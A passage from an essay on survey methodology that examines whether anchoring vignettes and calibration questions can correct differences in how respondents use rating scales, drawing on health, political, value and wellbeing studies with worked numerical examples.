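| Thresholds | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 0, 20, 40, 60 | 20, 40, 60, 80 |
| Perceived levels of the characters | 30 and 70 | 30 and 70 | 50 and 90 |
| Distance between the characters | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Ratings of the characters | 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Self-rating | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Own level | 60 to 80 | 40 to 60 | 60 to 80 |

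The last two columns contain the same ratings, order and distance. The correction always assumes that the thresholds differ, so it places group B 20 points below group A. If group B instead perceives the characters as healthier than group A does, the two groups are equally healthy and the correction has created the difference. This is the same identification problem that self-ratings have, except that the unknown level is the character's instead of the respondent's.

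A test of distances can show that two groups see different levels in a set of vignettes, but not which vignettes they see differently. Suppose that group A perceives three characters at 30, 50 and 70, while group B perceives distances of 20 and 40 between them. Group B may see the healthiest character as 20 points healthier than group A does, or it may see the other two as 20 points less healthy. The choice of reference vignette is arbitrary, so it can't show which explanation is right. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for detecting such bias in questionnaires and tests, describes a similar problem, in which the choice of anchor items affects both the estimated difference between groups and the conclusions about which items are biased. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues therefore warn against discarding the vignettes that seem to fail and trusting the rest.

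### How often people agree on the order

Most early studies tested only the order. Lin and Lee, in the supplement to *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national (in)comparability of survey measures*, calculated how often respondents put vignettes in the intended order in six political datasets:

| Subject | Number of vignettes | Correct order, ties allowed | Correct order, no ties |
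|---|---|---|---|
| Political efficacy, China and Mexico | 5 | 34.8% | 0.6% |
| Democracy, African countries | 3 | 86.1% | 42.7% |
| Left-right position, rated by experts | 3 | 88.4% | 71.9% |
| Political interest, 2015 study | 4 | 66.9% | 49.0% |
| Political interest, 2016 study | 3 | 72.0% | 53.6% |
| Left-right position, rated by voters | 3 | 61.8% | 42.4% |

The political efficacy data come from King and colleagues. (The text of the supplement gives their rate as 8%, which matches neither figure in its table.) The rates are low partly because of the number of vignettes, since five offer more chances for a mistake than three. On a five-point scale, random answers would put three vignettes in the right order 28% of the time if ties are allowed, but five vignettes only 4% of the time. Compared with random answers, 34.8% shows that many respondents understood at least part of the intended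 order. Allowing ties is lenient, however, because it counts people who give every character the same rating as correct, and 9% did so in the survey of voters.

People can also agree on the order while disagreeing about the levels. In the political efficacy data, Lin and Lee attribute 90% of the variation in average vignette ratings to the respondents' country and 10% to the differences between characters. They interpret this as severe DIF. If the variation between countries comes from thresholds, it is what the vignettes are supposed to correct. But if Chinese respondents imagined Moses and the others having more influence than Mexican respondents imagined them having, the correction made the Chinese respondents' own political say look too low.

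### Health vignettes across countries

Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues ran the largest test of distances, using World Health Organization data on 52,388 people in ten countries, including Ghana, India, Russia and the Netherlands. The surveys covered eight subjects, such as pain, sleep and memory. For each subject, about 12,000 people rated five vignettes.

With ties allowed, the proportion of respondents who put all five vignettes in the intended order ranged from 44% for sleep to 70% for mobility. It was below 60% in half of the 80 combinations of country and subject. Respondents in richer countries did no better. The overall rate was 59% in Ghana and 60% in the Netherlands.

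The test of distances rejected equivalence for all eight subjects (p < 0.001). The differences were not trivial, although even trivial differences can be statistically significant in samples this large. The table shows how far respondents placed four characters from the one in the worst pain, measured in standard deviations of the random error in perceptions. The figures are calculated from the published coefficients and are for men under 50 whose schooling ended at primary level.

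| Country | Least pain | Second least | Third least | Fourth least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 3.50 | 2.38 | 1.53 | 0.74 |
| United Kingdom | 4.40 | 3.26 | 2.26 | 1.48 |
| China | 3.80 | 2.40 | 2.30 | 1.78 |
| Mexico | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The British distances are all 0.7 to 0.9 larger than the Ghanaian ones. British respondents may have seen the worst-off character in more pain than Ghanaians did, or the other four in less pain. Respondents in China saw almost no difference between the second and third characters (0.10), whereas Ghanaians saw a clear one (0.85).

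The Mexican distances are all much smaller, which may be due to the wording of an answer option rather than the vignettes. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues suspect that some Mexicans took "Extreme/Cannot do" to mean that they couldn't answer the question. Only 14% of Mexicans chose it for the character in the worst pain, compared with 49% of respondents elsewhere.

Careless or uncertain answers could have the same effect. The model measures distances in units of random error and assumes this error is equally large everywhere. If Mexican perceptions were three times as noisy, the distances would look a third as large even if Mexicans saw the same levels on average. Mexicans put the vignettes in the intended order less than half the time on every subject, which fits this explanation. Noise can't explain the Chinese pattern, because it would shrink all the distances by the same proportion.

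People within one country also disagree about a vignette's level. In a survey of 4,528 mostly older Americans, respondents rated three similar vignettes per topic, and equivalence failed for all five topics. White men under 60 with no degree or diploma placed the characters with the mildest and worst pain 2.56 units apart, while those with a graduate degree placed them 3.65 units apart.

Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues checked the vignette correction against eye tests in six countries. Self-rated vision ranked the countries, from best to worst, as China, Mexico, Russia, South Africa, Ghana, India. The correction left this ranking unchanged, so it became neither more nor less accurate. The eye tests ranked the countries as Ghana, South Africa, China, Russia, India, Mexico, which has a correlation of −0.2 with the self-rated ranking. The researchers provisionally advise against using vignettes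 when the method's assumptions clearly fail. Someone who knows the local language and culture can often guess which way the raw self-ratings are biased, but the bias that remains after the correction is much harder to guess.

### Can equivalence hold within a country?

If cultural differences cause most of the disagreement, vignettes might still work for comparing people within one country. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* (Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues, 2013) tested this at sites in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa, Tanzania, Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. The respondents were all at least 50 years old; 9,375 rated five characters' mobility, and 8,788 rated the memory and learning of five others.

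Equivalence between countries failed on all four questions, with test statistics from 1,158 to 3,039 on 28 degrees of freedom. Hirve and colleagues tested whether perceived distances varied with age, sex or education within each country. For both mobility questions, equivalence held in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India and failed in the other four countries, which each had at least 1,003 respondents. But the Ghanaian, Kenyan and South African samples contained only 105 to 213 people, so the tests could easily have missed a violation. India's result is better evidence for equivalence because its sample had 1,307 people.

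India also passed for memory and learning, as did Tanzania, again with more than 1,000 respondents each. But Indians gave the character with the worst memory an average difficulty of 3.33 out of 5, slightly less than the 3.48 they gave the next worst. Ghanaians gave the worst-off character an average of 4.75. A country can pass the test because its people share an interpretation that the researchers didn't intend, or because everyone finds the characters equally hard to tell apart.

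Hirve and colleagues also tested response consistency in Ghana, South Africa and India, where they had measurements such as walking speed and word recall. The strict test rejected it in all three countries. However, the test statistics are surprisingly large for such small samples, which weakens this evidence because it suggests that the models may have fitted badly for other reasons. In Ghana, for example, the statistic for moving around was 1,011 on 24 degrees of freedom with 148 respondents. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues found much closer agreement between the two sets of thresholds for vision and mobility. But they aligned the two sets vertically before comparing them by eye, so they couldn't have noticed a uniform shift.

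### Attempts at repair

The simplest fix is to word the vignettes better. Grol-Prokopczyk (2018), in *In Pursuit of Anchoring Vignettes That Work*, tested health vignettes on 2,550 people in Wisconsin, some mentioning particular illnesses and medical procedures and others leaving them out. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a Swedish study, cites her conclusion that general vignettes are less likely to violate either assumption. Its four vignettes therefore describe fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life without naming a disease. This is compatible with the advice of Bago d'Uva and colleagues to describe specific activities, because a vignette can describe how far someone walks without giving a diagnosis.

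Researchers can also try to control whom respondents imagine. In an American sample of 1,765 people, Grol-Prokopczyk described the characters as "people your age" or gave each one an age close to the respondent's, as in "John, age 65". Both methods seemed to work better than the less prominent instructions in earlier surveys. She had no objective health measures, so she judged success by whether the implausible age pattern from the Wisconsin study disappeared. She also randomly assigned respondents characters of their own or the opposite sex. Differences between men's and women's ratings came mostly from the respondent's sex rather than the character's, so matching the character's sex to the respondent's matters less than researchers had assumed.

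With matching, however, a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old no longer rate the same character, so the correction works only if "John, age 50" and "John, age 80" seem equally healthy when the rest of the description is the same. Grol-Prokopczyk calls this assumption cross-character vignette equivalence. Testing it would require assuming that respondents use the same thresholds for both characters.

Huang and colleagues' extended model, which allows for unequal precision, can help when noise makes distances look smaller, but not when groups differ in how they perceive a vignette on average.

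Mixed refugee samples are a harder case because respondents differ in language, culture and experience of health care. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes* applies the method to refugees' ratings of their last visit to a doctor. Each vignette corresponds to one answer category. A visit with hours of waiting, for example, should be rated "very bad", and any other answer is a sign of DIF. This requires more than equivalence, because the researchers must also decide which answer is correct. Someone used to waiting all day could rate the visit "moderate" because they have a different threshold or because they imagine a different visit.

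Pictures leave less to the imagination. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, randomly assigned 3,149 Americans to rate characters in either photographs or text. The respondents were white, Black, English-speaking Hispanic or Spanish-speaking Hispanic. Pictures halved the time per vignette, from about 17 seconds to 8, and greatly increased the proportion who put three characters in the intended order without ties:

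| Subject | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Sleep | 17.7% | 74.0% |
| Mobility | 19.8% | 43.4% |
| Mood | 67.1% | 81.8% |

Equivalence failed for all four sets of pictures and for every set of texts except the one on sleep, where respondents could hardly tell the second and third characters apart. In both texts and pictures, respondents who took the survey in Spanish placed the mildest and worst pain characters about a quarter closer together than white respondents did.

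Hu and colleagues still recommend the correction, because corrected ratings of the four subjects fitted a model of overall health better than raw ratings did. This is weak support, since noise from the vignettes would weaken the correlations the model has to explain, which could also improve its fit. Hu and colleagues also expect that some subjects, such as political attitudes, may be too complex to show in a picture.

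## Can a vignette be written for a value?

A vignette about a value can describe only what a character does or says, so respondents have to infer how much the character cares about, for example, honesty. A photograph can't show this either, although it can show someone in pain. How well such vignettes work depends on whether the survey asks how important something is to people, where they stand between two policies, or how wrong an act is.

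### Importance: what someone gives up

One sign of how important something is to people is what they will give up for it. To anchor ratings of honesty, a researcher could describe three people who are each selling a car with a gearbox that is about to fail:

- Vera would lose a day's wages if she told the buyer about the gearbox. She says nothing.
- Tomas would tell the buyer if it cost him a day's wages. It would cost him a month's wages, so he says nothing.
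- Irene would also lose a month's wages. She tells the buyer.

An introduction would add that all three sellers could use the money and that no buyer could ever prove what the seller knew. After each description, respondents would answer "How important is honesty to this person?" on the same 1-to-10 scale they use for themselves.

The vignettes differ only in how much money honesty would cost the seller and in what the seller decides, so the characters' ranking on honesty is fairly clear. The cost is given in wages because a fixed sum would mean more to a poor seller than to a rich one. The seller has no chance of being found out, which makes it harder to mistake caution for honesty.

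Suppose that two respondents, Paul and Rosa, give these ratings:

| Respondent | Self-rating | Vera | Tomas | Irene | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | 9 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Rosa | 7 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Paul rates himself higher than Rosa rates herself, but he places himself below Irene, while Rosa places herself above Irene. After the correction, Rosa therefore has the higher rating for how much honesty matters to her.

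This conclusion requires Paul and Rosa to have the same understanding of how much Irene values honesty, and their own values may prevent that. Irene's choice shows how much she values honesty compared with money. A respondent who cares a lot about money will see a larger sacrifice than one who doesn't, and may infer that honesty matters more to Irene. Vignette equivalence can then fail because of the differences in values that the researcher wants to measure. Local customs could also change how respondents interpret a vignette. Where buyers expect to find the faults themselves, Vera's silence may look like ordinary bargaining.

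Response consistency is doubtful too. Respondents judge Irene by her conduct but may judge themselves by their ideals, so someone who once kept quiet about a gearbox can sincerely call honesty extremely important. A researcher could ask respondents what they would do in Irene's place and how much in wages they would be willing to lose. But that amount would already measure the value without a rating scale, so the vignettes would be unnecessary. People may also overestimate their own honesty when they answer.

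Schwartz's portrait questionnaires need a different kind of vignette, because respondents rate how much the person in each portrait is like them. To anchor that scale, they would have to rate how much the same person is like another fictional person, such as Irene. Comparing two fictional people is more complicated than rating either one.

Few researchers have tried vignettes on values. *On enhancing the cross-cultural comparability of Likert-Scale Personality and Value Measures* (He, Van De Vijver and colleagues, 2017) compared vignettes with several other corrections, using personality and value data from university students in 16 countries. The vignettes failed tests of measurement invariance, so they had some bias of their own. Correcting with them made the students' answers slightly more comparable, but none of the corrections achieved scalar invariance, which researchers need to compare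 averages between countries. Scores corrected with vignettes were also more internally consistent than raw scores, but this is weak evidence for the correction, because von Davier and colleagues showed that errors in vignette ratings can have the same effect.

In *A conversation with Jamis He* (European Journal of Personality, 2017), the study's lead author concludes that researchers should never assume that average scores from different cultures are comparable. She expects new question formats to help more than statistical corrections to ordinary rating scales.

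Conscientiousness is a personality trait rather than a value, but researchers can describe it through conduct, as they can honesty. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* used ratings of 30 hypothetical people to estimate how readily respondents choose the extremes and the middle of the scale. The 22 samples differed clearly on both. Such estimates don't need a fixed order of vignettes, but they assume that respondents in all samples see equally large differences between the characters. Respondents who see the diligent characters as more diligent and the careless ones as more careless will also choose the extremes more often.

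### Positions: hypothetical parties

Describing a position between two policies is easier, because the vignette can state the policies. Lin and Lee did this for the left–right scale in *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national (in)comparability of survey measures*. In early 2020, they surveyed 18,051 people in France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents placed three hypothetical parties, in random order, on a scale from 0 to 10, and then placed themselves.

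The descriptions covered regulation of the economy, redistribution, the size of government and cultural diversity. On all four, the left-wing party had the most left-wing position, the right-wing party had the most right-wing, and the remaining party was in between. Lin and Lee put the parties before the self-rating so that respondents would have these policies in mind when they placed themselves.

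To measure how much scale use differs between countries, they divided the variation in the placements into parts:

country share = (*C* + *CV*) / (*V* + *C* + *CV*).

*V* is the variance between vignettes. *C* is the variance between countries that place all the vignettes higher or lower, and *CV* is the variance that arises when a country places one vignette higher and another lower. The formula leaves out differences between individuals within a country. Lin and Lee also applied it to earlier political studies:

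| Subject | Country share |
|---|---|
| Political efficacy, China and Mexico | 0.903 |
| Left-right position, rated by voters | 0.112 |
| Political interest, 2015 study | 0.069 |
| Democracy, African countries | 0.054 |
| Political interest, 2016 study | 0.033 |
| Left-right position, rated by experts | 0.011 |

Lin and Lee conclude that people in Spain and Germany mean much the same thing by a 2 on the left–right scale, at least when they think of the scale in terms of these policies. An ordinary survey asks for a left–right position without describing any parties, so respondents may not have these policies in mind.

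The country share also depends on how far apart the researcher places the vignettes. If the variance between vignettes is 8 and countries contribute a variance of 1, the share is 1/9, or 0.11. If the vignettes were half as far apart, their variance would fall to 2 and the share would rise to 1/3, even if respondents used the scale as before. The parties in Lin and Lee's study cover most of the political spectrum, whereas the estimated levels of Alison, Moses and the other characters in the political efficacy study were close together. The spacing of the vignettes may therefore explain part of the difference between 0.112 and 0.903.

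Correcting the self-ratings left Spain furthest left and Germany next, and moved most other countries by only one or two places in the ranking from right to left. The exception was Poland, which fell from second furthest right to sixth or seventh, depending on how Lin and Lee treated tied and misordered vignettes. The drop in rank exaggerates the change, because seven of the nine countries had raw averages between 3.95 and 4.12 on a scale converted to run from 1 to 7. Poland went from 0.21 points above the nine-country average to about 0.1 below it.

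Poland's corrected position may not be better than its uncorrected one. Fewer than half of Polish respondents put the parties in the intended order, even with ties allowed. Lin and Lee note that left-wing parties in post-communist countries have often been economically conservative, and that right-wing populists in Poland and Hungary have won over many of the left's traditional voters. Someone used to such parties may find it odd that all four policies in a vignette point the same way, and may decide that one of them matters most. Polish respondents would then disagree with others about what "left" means, and changing the thresholds can't correct for that.

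Gere, Kollár and Stefkovics got less reassuring results in *Who's left, who's right?*, a larger survey of about 30,000 people interviewed by telephone in 30 European countries. The order in which respondents placed the vignettes, the average placements and the distances between them all showed statistically significant differences between countries. Such differences can still be small in a sample this large, so these results don't contradict a country share of 0.112. But Lin and Lee's reassuring result applies mainly to western Europe, and two eastern countries were enough to show this limit.

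### What experts' ratings add

Political scientists use similar vignettes to compare real parties. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, specialists place the parties of their own country, so British and Greek experts have no real party in common to rate. Vignettes describing hypothetical parties give them the same parties to place. *Anchoring the Experts* introduced these vignettes in the 2010 wave of the survey, for the economic left–right scale, and found only limited differences between European countries in how experts used the scale.

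Bakker, Jolly and Polk (2022), in *Analyzing the Cross-National Comparability of Party Positions*, extended the method to a scale closer to values, which runs from green, alternative and libertarian positions to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. Using 333 experts' placements of 249 parties from 2014, they estimated a shifter and a stretcher for each expert with a modern version of Aldrich and McKelvey's method. They expected the correction to make more difference on this scale than on the economic one, because its meaning varies from country to country, but it made less. The largest changes were on a scale of support for European integration, especially among Christian Democratic parties, which the experts had placed further towards the supportive end than their ratings of the hypothetical parties implied. Bakker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the experts were influenced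 by these parties' historical role in building the European Union.

The newest study, *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), covers 434 parties, 48 countries and 666 experts. Its raw and corrected party positions correlate at 0.992. Some experts nevertheless saw the hypothetical parties differently. American experts placed a party that "advocates welfare policies within a market economy" further left than experts elsewhere did. Danish experts placed a party that wants small government further right, which probably reflects their experience of a generous welfare state.

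A correlation of 0.992 seems to show that scale use hardly matters, but it is so high partly because parties differ so much. Suppose that parties' true positions have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and that scale use adds unrelated differences with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between raw and true positions is then

2.4 / √(2.4² + 0.3²) = 0.992.

Countries' average values usually lie much closer together than communist and free-market parties do. If their standard deviation were also 0.3, the same differences in scale use would lower the correlation to

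0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.71.

The expert studies also test the correction on an easier case than a survey of values. Experts rate real and hypothetical parties, so the correction doesn't require them to judge themselves by the thresholds they use for others. They know the subject, and nearly all of them put the hypothetical parties in the intended order.

Even so, the experts' own politics affected their ratings. An earlier version of the study, *A global scale of economic left-right party positions* (2023), compared the experts' estimated shifters with their own positions and found that right-leaning experts tended to place parties further left. If experts' own positions affect where they think "left" begins, the same is likely true of ordinary people judging right and wrong.

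### Verdicts: why acts can't anchor themselves

When a survey asks how wrong certain acts are, everyone already rates the same list, so the acts seem to be ready-made anchors. In this invented example, A and B rate three acts from 1 (not wrong at all) to 10 (extremely wrong):

| Act | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping a queue | 4 | 2 |
| Dodging a fare | 6 | 4 |
| Taking a bribe | 9 | 7 |

A rates every act two points higher than B. If jumping a queue and taking a bribe serve as anchors, the linear formula sets them to 0 and 1. The corrected rating of fare-dodging is then (6 − 4) / (9 − 4) = 0.4 for A and (4 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.4 for B. The correction removes the whole gap, so A and B appear to agree about every act.

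A and B may agree, with A simply giving higher numbers for the same degree of disapproval. But the ratings would be the same if A considered each of these acts more seriously wrong than B does. The correction rules out this second possibility by assumption, because vignette equivalence here means that everyone sees the same degree of wrongness in an act. In a health survey, the pain in a vignette belongs to the character, so readers can be right or wrong about it. Here, the degree of wrongness is the respondent's own judgement, which is what the survey is supposed to measure.

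Adding more acts doesn't help, because A could also judge each of those more severely. Choosing acts that everyone condemns, such as torturing someone for fun, doesn't help much either. If all respondents answer 10, their answers don't show where their lower thresholds are. If the answers differ, the researcher again has to decide whether the respondents disagree or use the scale differently.

Some disagreements can be detected even when respondents use the scale differently. As long as respondents give higher numbers to acts they consider worse, their ratings show how they rank the acts, apart from ties and random error. If B had rated taking a bribe below dodging a fare, no difference in thresholds could explain the disagreement with A.

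Relative distances between ratings are also informative, but only if both respondents' ratings are a linear function of their judgments. If B had rated the acts 2, 6 and 7, fare-dodging would be (6 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.8 of the way from the lowest-rated act to the highest, instead of 0.4. Shifting and stretching A's ratings could not produce these, so under linearity B would consider fare-dodging closer to bribery than A does. But if the thresholds between rating points were unevenly spaced, A and B could still agree about the acts.

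The ratings can't show whether A is stricter than B overall. They also can't show whether someone who spreads their ratings widely sees large moral differences between acts or just uses more of the scale. These limits are serious, since people who call one society more permissive than another usually mean that it condemns less overall. Moral psychologists often measure moral judgement with short descriptions of wrongful acts, also called vignettes, but these can't anchor the ratings either.

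Vignettes could describe people judging an act, rather than the act alone. For example, Omar thinks that a friend who dodged a fare should pay the money back, but he isn't angry with her. Lucia reports the friend to the police and never speaks to her again. Respondents would rate how wrong Omar and Lucia each consider fare-dodging, and then how wrong they consider it themselves. Respondents could disagree with each other about fare-dodging, as long as they agreed on how strongly Omar disapproves of it and how strongly Lucia does.

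That condition is still hard to meet. Reporting a friend to the police is a far more drastic step where the police beat suspects than where the usual penalty is a small fine. Someone who would never report a friend may also see more anger in Lucia than someone who considers it a duty. But these vignettes at least don't require people to agree about fare-dodging, which is the subject of the survey question.

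### When a threshold is part of the value

Rosa gave Irene, one of the car sellers, only 6 out of 10, although Irene lost a month's wages by being honest with the buyer. Rosa may avoid high numbers on every subject. Or she may think that warning the buyer was the least Irene could do, and that honesty is truly important only to people who would give up more. If so, her high threshold is a moral view, but the correction treats it as a difference in scale use.

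Researchers have interpreted such thresholds in both ways. Zhou (2024), in *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, treats them as a finding. People in authoritarian countries tend to report more trust in their governments than people in democracies do. Earlier explanations were that people in authoritarian countries are afraid to tell the truth, have been persuaded by propaganda, or have governments that perform better. Zhou used vignettes to test whether they also expect less.

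In an online survey in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States, Zhou found lower standards for political trust and government responsiveness in authoritarian countries, especially in comparisons between fully authoritarian countries and full democracies. A second survey compared Beijing with Taipei, which have similar cultures and a common language. Zhou concludes that fast economic growth probably lowers standards and that authoritarian rule in itself doesn't. It is hard to separate these causes by comparing only two cities, though Zhou adds a case study of Taiwan's economic history. Respondents in different countries may also have imagined different governments.

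*A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* (Gengler and Mitchell, 2016) treats the same kind of difference as an error to remove. It uses vignettes about economic well-being and political efficacy from three nationally representative surveys in Qatar between 2013 and 2015. Qatari citizens are unusually homogeneous, so cultural differences should have had little effect. Thresholds still varied with age, sex, education and social class, and ignoring this variation led to misleading conclusions. Correcting only for nationality would therefore leave errors in comparisons between a country's social groups, and between countries with different proportions of those groups.

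Whether to correct depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a rich and a poor Qatari both call their households' economic situations "average". If the researcher wants to know how well off they are, the correction should remove the effect of the rich person's higher threshold, which hides a real difference. A researcher studying how satisfied they are should leave that effect in, because people are satisfied when their situation meets their own standards.

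The same applies to trust in government. Respondents with low standards may truly be content with a mediocre government, while those with high standards may protest against a better one. Correcting for standards makes a rating of trust closer to a rating of the government's performance. Zhou warns that ignoring standards can lead to wrong predictions of political behaviour.

The case for correcting is stronger for importance ratings. If Rosa would give up more for honesty than Irene did, and Paul would give up less, then honesty matters more to Rosa than to Paul in the sense that affects what she does. Her demanding idea of "very important" makes her rating lower than Paul's, so a researcher who doesn't correct for this would rank them in the wrong order. The main objection is that the correction discards her demanding standard, which may affect how she treats other people. She might think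 Paul isn't honest enough, even if he sees nothing wrong with his own behaviour.

When respondents judge acts, their threshold for "wrong" can hardly be separated from their moral view. Someone who calls an act wrong as soon as it inconveniences anybody has a stricter moral view than someone who reserves the word for serious harm. An exception is when thresholds differ only because of language, such as when a translation of "wrong" sounds harsher than the original.

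Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish a moral standard from a habit of answering. If Rosa also gives low ratings to neutral objects, she probably avoids high numbers in general. If her threshold moves when the researcher rewords the answer categories, it depends at least partly on their wording. If her threshold predicts how she acts, for example whether she ends a friendship over a lie, it is more than a habit of answering. None of these tests is conclusive, since a strict person may also be strict about neutral things.

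CHOPIT estimates thresholds and latent positions together, so researchers can report both. King and colleagues used Chinese respondents' low thresholds to correct their ratings of how much political say they have. If the model's assumptions hold, those thresholds are also a finding about what the respondents expect from politics.

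## Can ratings of neutral objects reveal how a respondent uses the scale?

People have little reason to disagree about how dark a grey circle is, though they can disagree about how wrong fare-dodging is or how much a fictional car seller values honesty. If one person rates the circle 70 out of 100 and another rates it 50, the first probably gives higher numbers in general. Benjamin and colleagues measure scale use with items like this, which they call calibration questions. The true answer to a calibration question is the same for everyone, so differences in the answers reveal scale use.

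### What the survey asked

Benjamin and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, in the second half of 2022. Of the 5,970 people who completed the survey, 3,358 passed the quality checks and gave the necessary personal details. They rated 33 aspects of their own wellbeing and answered 18 calibration questions, all on a slider from 0 ("Lowest level possible") to 100 ("Highest level possible").

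Nine of the calibration questions were visual. Respondents rated the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of regions on an invented continent. The researchers avoided images that seem good or bad and properties with a natural unit, such as the percentage of a circle that is shaded. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information and freedom from crime. Respondents had to imagine these situations in their own lives, which the guide on King's website advises against. But in a follow-up survey, vignettes about other people had nearly the same correlations with wellbeing ratings.

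### Correcting one rating

The model is the shifter and stretcher equation with two kinds of error added:

rating − *c* = shifter + stretcher × (*w* − *c* + perception error) + response error.

As before, *w* is the rating people would give on average. Respondents may misjudge the object (perception error) or put the slider in the wrong place (response error). The central point *c* was about 60 in these data.

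To estimate one person's scale use, the researchers average everyone's ratings of each calibration question and fit a straight line through that person's ratings plotted against the averages. The slope of the line is the stretcher, and its height above *c* at the central point is the shifter. Suppose that Nora rates three circles as follows:

| Circle | Average rating | Nora's rating |
|---|---|---|
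| Light | 30 | 55 |
| Medium | 60 | 70 |
| Dark | 90 | 85 |

Nora's ratings rise by 30 points where the average rises by 60, so her stretcher is 0.5. She gives 70 to the circle that others rate 60, so her shifter is 10. If she rates her happiness at 65, the corrected rating is

60 + (65 − 60 − 10) / 0.5 = 50.

Someone with average scale use who answers 60 is therefore happier than Nora, despite giving a lower number.

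Nora's scale use would not be very unusual. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that shifters have a standard deviation of 7.9 points and that 95% of stretchers lie between 0.4 and 1.6. Characteristics such as age, income and religion explained only 7% of the variance in shifters and 14% of the variance in stretchers. A correction that relies on these characteristics, as the original CHOPIT does, would miss most of the differences between individuals.

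### Why the correction is unreliable for one person

Nora's circle ratings fit a straight line perfectly, which real ratings never do. Suppose that she rates her happiness at 85, and that small errors change her ratings of the light and dark circles by five points each:

| Nora's ratings of the circles | Estimated stretcher | Corrected happiness |
|---|---|---|
| 55, 70, 85 (no error) | 0.50 | 90 |
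| 60, 70, 80 | 0.33 | 105 |
| 50, 70, 90 | 0.67 | 82.5 |

One error puts her corrected rating above the top of the scale. If both errors are equally likely, the average corrected rating is 93.75, although the right answer is 90. The errors in the stretcher average to zero, but the corrected rating is still too high on average because dividing by a number that is too small raises it more than dividing by one that is too large lowers it. The correction is therefore biased as well as noisy. Even with 18 questions, the average standard error of a person's stretcher was 0.27, almost as large as the real variation between people (a standard deviation of 0.29).

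Benjamin and colleagues therefore estimate properties of the whole sample: the average of a rating, its variance, its covariance with another rating, and its covariance with a characteristic such as income, which regressions require. For the regression, they predict the answer each person would give at the average level of happiness and subtract it from their actual answer, which avoids dividing by the stretcher. If the average is 68, Nora's predicted answer is 70 + 0.5 × 8 = 74, so her rating of 65 is 9 points below it.

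Nora's true happiness is 18 points below average (50 against 68), so this method corrects her shifter but not her stretcher. It still gives the right regression coefficients unless the people who stretch the scale most also have an unusual relationship between happiness and income. A second method doesn't have this limitation. Across 33 wellbeing ratings and 29 characteristics, only nine of the 957 coefficients differed detectably between the two methods.

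### Which results changed

The correction made little difference to the regression for life satisfaction, but it changed several coefficients in the one for freedom from anxiety. One was for religious attendance, which respondents reported in six steps from "Never" to "More than once a week". Before the correction, each step up went with 1.9 more points of life satisfaction and 1.8 more points of freedom from anxiety. Afterwards, the figures were 1.6 and 0.9.

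The estimates of scale use explain why. With each step of attendance, the shifter was 0.66 points higher and the stretcher 0.04 lower. Attendance therefore raises the rating of something with an average rating of *w* by

0.66 − 0.04 × (*w* − 60) points per step.

For life satisfaction, which averaged about 67, this is roughly 0.4 points. For freedom from anxiety, which averaged 54, it is 0.9 points, or half of the original association. Other groups showed a similar pattern, with ratings close together for things that people rated around 70 on average and further apart for things they rated around 55. A values survey may need the same precaution, because the right correction for family, which nearly everyone rates highly, could be wrong for a value that people rate only moderately.

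Differences in scale use can also produce a spurious factor in a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. When Benjamin and colleagues ran one on their uncorrected data, the second factor mostly separated questions with high average ratings from questions with low ones (a correlation of 0.67). They think this is an artefact of the stretcher, because people who use more of the scale rate the first group higher and the second group lower. In a values questionnaire, the same artefact could look like a conflict between popular and unpopular values.

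The variance of reported wellbeing fell by more than half. For life satisfaction, it fell from 662 to 274. Only about a fifth of the reduction, or roughly 12% of the original variance, came from correcting for scale use. The rest came from removing random error. The researchers couldn't measure that error directly in the wellbeing ratings, so they assumed it was as large as in the calibration questions.

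To check the correction, the researchers asked respondents to rate their height on the slider and, elsewhere in the survey, to give it in feet and inches. After the correction, the standardised coefficient linking the two rose from 0.49 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Some of this improvement may be unrelated to scale use, because the calculation also divides by a standard deviation from which the researchers had removed random error. If removing the error halved the variance, that alone would raise 0.49 to 0.69.

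### How much scale use is the same for every topic?

Correcting happiness ratings with ratings of circles assumes that people use the scale the same way for both. Benjamin and colleagues call scale use that is common to all topics "general" and scale use that is specific to one topic "dimensional". To measure the general part, they gave 701 people 388 calibration questions on 60 topics and, for each topic, calculated how well scale use on the other 59 predicted scale use on that one. After removing random error, they found that the general part accounted for 56% to 60% of the variance in scale use.

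Even a perfect measurement of general scale use would therefore leave a lot uncorrected. If differences in scale use on some topic have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100. Removing 60% of that variance leaves 40, or a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

The general share rose to 76% when the researchers left out the visual questions and the vignettes about topics such as government corruption. People may use the scale more consistently within this narrower set of topics. But they may also fill the gaps in every vignette with details from their own lives, which would make their answers consistent for a reason other than scale use.

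The same doubt applies to the link with wellbeing. People who rated the visual items higher also rated their own lives slightly higher (a correlation of 0.12). For the vignettes, the correlation was 0.39. Vignettes may capture scale use that is specific to wellbeing, or happy people may imagine happier versions of the situations described.

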